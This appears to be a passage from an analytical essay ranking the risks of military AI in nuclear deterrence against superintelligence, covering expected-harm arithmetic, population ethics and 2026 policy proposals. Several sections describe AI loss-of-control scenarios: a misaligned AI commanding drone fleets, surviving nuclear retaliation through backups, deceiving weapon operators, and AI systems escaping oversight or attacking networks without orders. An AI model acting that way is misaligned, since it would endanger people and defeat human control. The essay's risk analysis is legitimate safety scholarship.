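One objection is that a country may not know when to act. The Modern War Institute notes that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. A new superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, so a nervous government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

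Sabotage could also escalate. If spying and hacking failed, a country could carry out its threat only by bombing a rival that might have nuclear weapons. The rival might also see even a cyberattack on a data centre as the start of a larger attack.

History gives some reason to doubt that leaders would go this far. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad it would be to lose a race for superintelligence.

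In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that preventive war is a risk, especially if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They conclude that countries should cooperate instead of racing.

Safe missile submarines would make a preventive attack less tempting, because a country that trusted its submarines would have less to fear from losing the AI race. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. It might win more conventional wars far from its rivals' territory, but it would still have to fear retaliation if it attacked them directly.

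Fear of losing could also make countries careless with their own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. If three countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 27%. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher than that.

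### Would arming AI make a loss of control worse?

An AI that escaped human control could do more harm if it already had weapons. RAND researchers thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction, including control of important physical systems. A military that put a general-purpose AI in charge of ships, drones and missiles would give it some of that control in advance.

Whether the two dangers are separate depends largely on what the AI does. Software that only recognises the sounds of submarines can't make plans, so putting it on an armed drone creates a risk of mistaken attacks but not of a takeover. A general-purpose system that commands a whole fleet is more worrying. Navies want underwater drones that can work for days without contact and ignore an enemy's false orders. Those abilities would also make the drones hard to recall if the system commanding them went wrong.

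But the drones would eventually run out of energy and weapons. A rogue fleet would be a short-lived danger unless the AI also controlled ports and factories, or its attacks started a war between nuclear powers.

An enemy could also cause the loss of control by accident. The Modern War Institute warns that false sensor readings and corrupted data might damage whatever keeps an advanced AI aligned with its operators' intentions. A country that deceived an enemy's AI to protect its submarines might therefore make that AI more dangerous. This is speculation about systems that don't exist yet, and no experiment supports it. If it is right, nuclear powers would have a shared interest in not interfering with one another's nuclear-related AI.

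Nuclear deterrence might not work on a misaligned AI. Governments fear retaliation because they want their people and cities to survive. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could restore itself from backups, so it might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. To recover, it would still need enough working computers and power stations, which might not survive a nuclear war.

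Keeping AI away from weapons would reduce some of these risks, but a misaligned system could still deceive the people who control the weapons. The false report about the Chinese ship misled American forces, though nobody has suggested that the AI was trying to mislead them.

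## How should the two dangers be ranked?

Ranking the two dangers by how much harm extra effort on each would prevent is more useful than ranking them by size alone. A government or donor deciding where to put its next million dollars also has to consider how tractable and neglected each danger is.

### How to calculate a priority

The calculation multiplies the expected harm by the share of it that the extra effort would remove:

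harm prevented = chance × harm × share removed

The share usually shrinks as more people join. One simple assumption is that each 1% increase in effort reduces the danger by t%, where t measures tractability. If n people already work on the danger, then

share removed by one more person = t/n

Suppose t is 0.1, so 1% more effort reduces the danger by 0.1%. One more person reduces the danger by 0.01% if 1,000 people already work on it, and by 0.1% if only 100 do.

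The assumption fails when a single obstacle blocks all progress. If one country can veto a treaty, another hundred treaty experts may achieve nothing.

### One example, counted twice

Suppose that over the next 20 years, military AI of all kinds has a 2% chance of causing a nuclear war that kills two billion people, and superintelligence has a 0.4% chance of killing all eight billion. Suppose also that one in 100 such wars leads to extinction generations later because civilisation never recovers. These numbers are invented, and were chosen to be close enough that the ranking depends on how the harm is counted.

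| | Military AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 2% | 0.4% |
| Expected deaths, people alive today | 40 million | 32 million |
| Chance of extinction | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss, including 100 billion future people | 60 million | 432 million |

If extra effort would remove the same share of either danger, military AI ranks first when only people alive today are counted, but including 100 billion future people puts superintelligence ahead by a factor of seven.

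The ranking flips long before 100 billion. If F is the number of future people who count, the expected losses are

military AI: 40 million + 0.0002F

superintelligence: 32 million + 0.004F

The two dangers rank equally when F, the number of future people counted, is about 2.1 billion. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so the ranking reverses for anyone who counts the children born over about the next 16 years.

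Neglectedness can reverse the ranking again. If ten times as many people worked on superintelligence as on military AI, and t were the same for both, one more person working on military AI would remove ten times as large a share of its danger as one more person working on superintelligence would. Military AI would then come first even with 100 billion future people included.

The ranking doesn't always flip in real forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction, so their ranking could flip as in the example. The specialists thought AI was more likely to cause either, so their ranking would stay the same. Those estimates cover nuclear war from every cause, however. At the middle-case figure of 0.3% for submarine hunting alone, two billion deaths would give an expected toll of 6 million,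 which puts the drones behind superintelligence on both counts.

### Should future people count?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was bigger, because only the second would prevent all the lives and achievements that might have followed. On this view, people's lives matter equally regardless of when or where they are born.

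One objection is that someone who is never born has not lost anything. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would still be terrible, but only because of the harm to people alive at the time.

Parfit also found a difficulty with caring only about harm to particular people. A major decision, such as whether to fight a nuclear war, changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. A child born into the ruins a century later would not have existed without the war, so it is hard to say that the war made that child worse off. Someone who holds this view might have to ignore the suffering of everyone born after the first few decades.

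A more practical objection is that the future may be short. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every year from all causes, it would last another 100 years on average, long enough for about 13 billion births. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think extinction is likely should therefore place less value on preventing any one cause of it. With 13 billion future people in the example, superintelligence still ranks first, but by a factor of two instead of seven.

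Counting future people can also lead to conclusions that look absurd. If ten quadrillion people might live after us, a project with a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction would save ten million lives on average, so it would rank above a project certain to save a million. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism. It lets a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweigh everything else, so anyone can win the argument by naming a larger benefit.

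One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, but whether a risk falls below it depends on the period chosen. A risk of 1 in 20,000 per year would be ignored each year, although it adds up to about 0.5% over a century. A better remedy is to distrust the estimated probability itself. Nobody can tell a one in a billion chance of changing the distant future from a one in a trillion chance, so we learn very little by multiplying either by ten quadrillion.

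This objection only slightly weakens the case for working on superintelligence, because the estimates of that danger are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction through AI, 0.38% by 2100, is far above any sensible threshold for ignoring a danger. The chance that one more person makes the difference is tiny, but that is true of both dangers. In the example, someone who removes a ten-thousandth of the danger from superintelligence has a 4 in 10 million chance of preventing the disaster, and the same person would have only a 2 in a million chance of preventing the nuclear war. Anyone who refuses to act on small chances would therefore have to ignore both dangers.

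One advantage of counting only people alive today is that people can check whether their efforts helped. But it is an odd rule for governments. The US Navy is building submarines to protect Americans in the 2080s, many of whom are not yet born.

### Does the danger that comes first deserve priority?

If near-term military AI leads to a nuclear war, there may be nobody left who can deal with superintelligence. How much this matters depends on how likely the war is. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war before superintelligence arrives, and the war would make all earlier work on AI safety useless. That work would still keep 95% of its expected value. If the chance were 50%, it would lose half.

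Geist assumed that the drones would come first. Several recent forecasts put superintelligence before transparent oceans, so the argument from timing now counts against his example. Preparations for sensors that might appear in 2045 would be wasted if people lost control of AI in 2030. They might also be less valuable if people kept control, because a superintelligence could then help solve the problem.

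The argument still supports urgent work on AI in intelligence and early warning, since militaries are already using or developing it. A war between the United States and China would also make it much harder for them to cooperate on AI afterwards, so preventing one has a benefit that the table leaves out.

### What governments could do about military AI

A navy could promise not to hunt missile submarines. Stefanick quotes a study of China's submarine force that suggests weighing the military advantages of hunting them against the risk of nuclear use. The study mentions limits on anti-submarine warfare against China's missile submarines and the forces that support them.

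This promise would be very hard to verify, because an attack submarine in a bastion might be looking for either missile submarines or other attack submarines, and its own government would want to keep its location secret. The United States would also give up something valuable. As Stefanick explains, even an occasional threat to the bastions makes China and Russia guard them with many ships, aircraft and attack submarines that they could otherwise use elsewhere. Public American strategy no longer emphasises that threat, but no agreement prevents its return. In 2018 the head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that an armed Chinese missile submarine would be a capability that "must be countered".

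Protected patrol areas would be easier to check. Two countries could agree to keep their attack submarines and underwater drones out of certain waters where the other's submarines patrol. Each country could then use its own seabed sensors to look for intruders in its area, rather than trust the other's word.

But the bargain would favor Russia and China. American missile submarines hide in the open ocean, so they have little need for a sanctuary, while Russia and China would gain a refuge for their attack submarines as well as their missile submarines. China might also treat an agreed zone in the South China Sea as support for its claims there. Strategists discussed such zones during the Cold War, but the superpowers never agreed on any.

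Rules for encounters with drones look more achievable, because both sides lose from a collision. One model is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which required their ships to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks. A version for drones could set a minimum distance from any submarine and require the owner of a lost drone to answer questions about it quickly. A submarine's crew would know if a drone had come too close, and a captured drone would be good evidence. The rules could not require navies to announce where their drones were, since that would defeat the purpose of most drones.

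Leaders have the strongest incentive to agree on human control of nuclear launch, because they don't want a machine to start a war for them. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main weakness of such a commitment is that it's hard to verify. An inspector could count missiles, but no government would let a rival read the software in its command system, and an engineer could change that software the day after an inspection.

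The most formal talks have gone badly. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. A dozen countries wanted to finish within a year.

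The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold describes how the text shrank overnight:

1. The majority first gave up the commitment to a protocol, which would be legally binding, and offered to negotiate "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.
2. By about two in the morning the text no longer settled whether any of it would be binding, but it still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.
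3. Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate".
4. At half past three the delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold clearly favours a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia. Ziegler, a law professor, also reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

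Supporters could write a treaty somewhere else, as other governments did for landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that one, and a drone treaty without them would leave out the countries most likely to hunt one another's missile submarines. Even a strong agreement might miss the main problem, because rules on autonomous weapons would cover a drone that decides by itself to fire a torpedo but probably not an unarmed drone that only listens. A listening drone could also make a government fear for its submarines.

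### What governments could do about superintelligence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that preventing the risks now required slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work had time to keep up. In November he turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the technology industry, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

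- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block both their release and further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
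- Models that passed certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause. He thinks a pause would be infeasible, would deny people the benefits of AI, and might let authoritarian states build it first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

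The waiting period is the most original idea. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waited 14 days to use it would lose less than three days of progress at the old speed (14 × 0.2). If the model would make research ten times as fast, the company would lose 126 days of progress at the old speed (14 × 9). The rule would therefore slow companies only a little while AI improves steadily, but a lot if an intelligence explosion begins, which is also when they would be most tempted to break it.

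Evaluators inside a company could check compliance by looking at what its computers were running. They would find it harder to decide whether a new model was "significantly" more capable, or whether a supposed safety experiment was really meant to improve the next model. Verification is much weaker across borders. Satellite images can show a Chinese data centre, but not whether a new model inside is improving its successor.

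Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of the plan. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days and has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, and the newspaper attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only a few weeks. Six weeks is still a real sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Parekh reports from the essay.

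The company's lobbying reflects less well on it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argues that it might even have made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. The November outline is tougher, but other companies would have to accept it too, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

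*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills now before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No formal Republican backer |
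| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release | No formal Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow | One Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan and would be the easiest to enforce, because the government would have staff on site. Its weakness is that most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the main rules would start around the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not to happen by then.

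Congress has also been slow. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

For now, American policy relies mainly on cooperation with the AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the voluntary accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may prove too harsh, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Two weeks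 before the accord, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, had asked the Senate in a coalition letter for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that under voluntary openness companies disclose only what they choose to.

Britain has proposed an international agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) bases the compact on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

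Most governments can commit to human control without giving up much, so they have good reason to agree. But the G20 also works by consensus, its members include both of the countries that resisted binding rules in Geneva, and it has no inspectors. A promise to keep control is also less useful if nobody knows how to keep control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

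On the whole, the danger from superintelligence is now easier to act on than the danger from military AI. A few companies in two countries build the most advanced systems, evaluators have begun to work inside some of them, and serious legislation exists. Rules on submarine hunting would require rival navies to reveal or give up some of their most secret operations. Rules for drone encounters and human control of nuclear launch are exceptions, because governments would give up little by adopting them.

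### Who is working on each danger?

Research on the dangers of superintelligence has grown much larger since 2015, when only a few small institutes did it. In 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems. Early that year, one donor, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical research in one round of grants.

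These figures are already out of date. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. These transfers alone equal more than a tenth of McAleese's worldwide count.

Charitable foundations gave very roughly $50 million a year to work on nuclear dangers in the late 2010s. The largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, then withdrew. Only a small part of the money went to AI, and probably very little of that to submarines. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study catastrophic risk at Cambridge, reviewed their field and found that, with few exceptions, it had paid little attention to military uses of AI. They concluded that swarms of armed drones were unlikely to kill a million people soon, because existing weapons could do so more cheaply, and that AI's links with nuclear weapons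 deserved more concern.

Governments spend far more than charities, but much of their money goes to military vessels rather than to negotiating limits on submarine hunting. The United States is paying more than $100 billion for its next missile submarines, which help protect its second strike. Congress has provided another $5 billion for uncrewed vessels, some of which may one day threaten another country's second strike.

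So the funding situation Geist described has partly reversed. The effect of AI on nuclear stability is now the more neglected subject, and one more good researcher might make a large difference to it. But to make it the higher priority, the gap in the number of researchers would have to outweigh differences in the size of the dangers and in how easily people can reduce them. AI companies also spend vastly more on making their systems more capable than anyone spends on making them safe, so even 1,100 people may be far too few.

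### Is superintelligence a distraction?

Geist thought concern about superintelligence drew attention and money away from existing dangers. The claim about attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed different groups news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried people were about various dangers.

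The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Every group was much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments are large enough to rule out a strong effect on this kind of worry. But a comparison between two groups of 2,700 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a very small distraction could go undetected. Participants also saw the headlines only once, and briefly. Years of news about killer machines might have a different effect, although it is hard to see why the effect would be the opposite.

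The results are much weaker evidence about Geist's complaint. Bias and job losses are not nuclear dangers, and the participants did not have to make any trade-offs. People can worry fully about two problems at once, but a foundation that funds one has less money for the other. Showing whether budgets compete would require following the same donors or agencies over time to see whether a new AI programme led to cuts elsewhere. Also, Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, but the attention of officials and admirals matters most here.

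*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same experiments to argue that concern about one AI danger usually strengthens concern about others. Politics in 2026 gives this some support, since incidents in which AI systems escaped oversight led to demands for audits, which could also catch other kinds of fault. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture rapid growth. They find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health work better. If they are right, warnings about superintelligence may distract few people from other dangers, but may also be a poor way to win support for action.

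The strongest evidence for Geist is Maas and colleagues' finding that researchers who study global catastrophes spent years on future AI and wrote little about the AI that militaries were buying. Future AI may have distracted this small research community from military AI. Or perhaps these researchers came to the field because of superintelligence and would never have studied naval sonar.

### Work that helps with both

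Ranking one danger first does not mean that it should get all the effort. Each additional person working on a danger achieves less, so eventually the next person would do more good on the other one. In the simple model, with equal t, the best split is proportional to expected harm. In the earlier example, someone who counts only living people would give military AI 56% of the total effort, and someone who also counts 100 billion future people would still give it 12%.

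Some measures reduce both dangers, and they can save more lives than measures aimed at only one. In the example, counting only living people, a measure that removed 0.5% of each danger would save 360,000 lives on average, while one that removed 0.8% of the military danger alone would save 320,000.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing might help with both dangers. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards one for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use the same line to explain that a drone had malfunctioned near a submarine, or that an AI model had attacked a computer network without orders. Such a message would be better than silence, even if neither side fully trusted the other.

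Independent testing also helps with both dangers. A military that buys a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence needs to know how often it invents facts, and evaluators inside AI companies need to know whether it deceives its users. Many of the same tests would serve both. Better security helps with both dangers too, because a thief who stole a powerful model could use it for military purposes or run it without any safeguards. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during its delay.

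Keeping general-purpose AI out of nuclear command would also help with both dangers. So would not hunting missile submarines, because a country that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less to fear from a rival's AI.

The two aims can also conflict. If the United States slowed its AI companies and China did not, American officials might fear falling behind and push harder for military AI. For this reason, Amodei wants to combine pacing with strict controls on chip exports, but the controls may make China less willing to cooperate on submarines or other issues.
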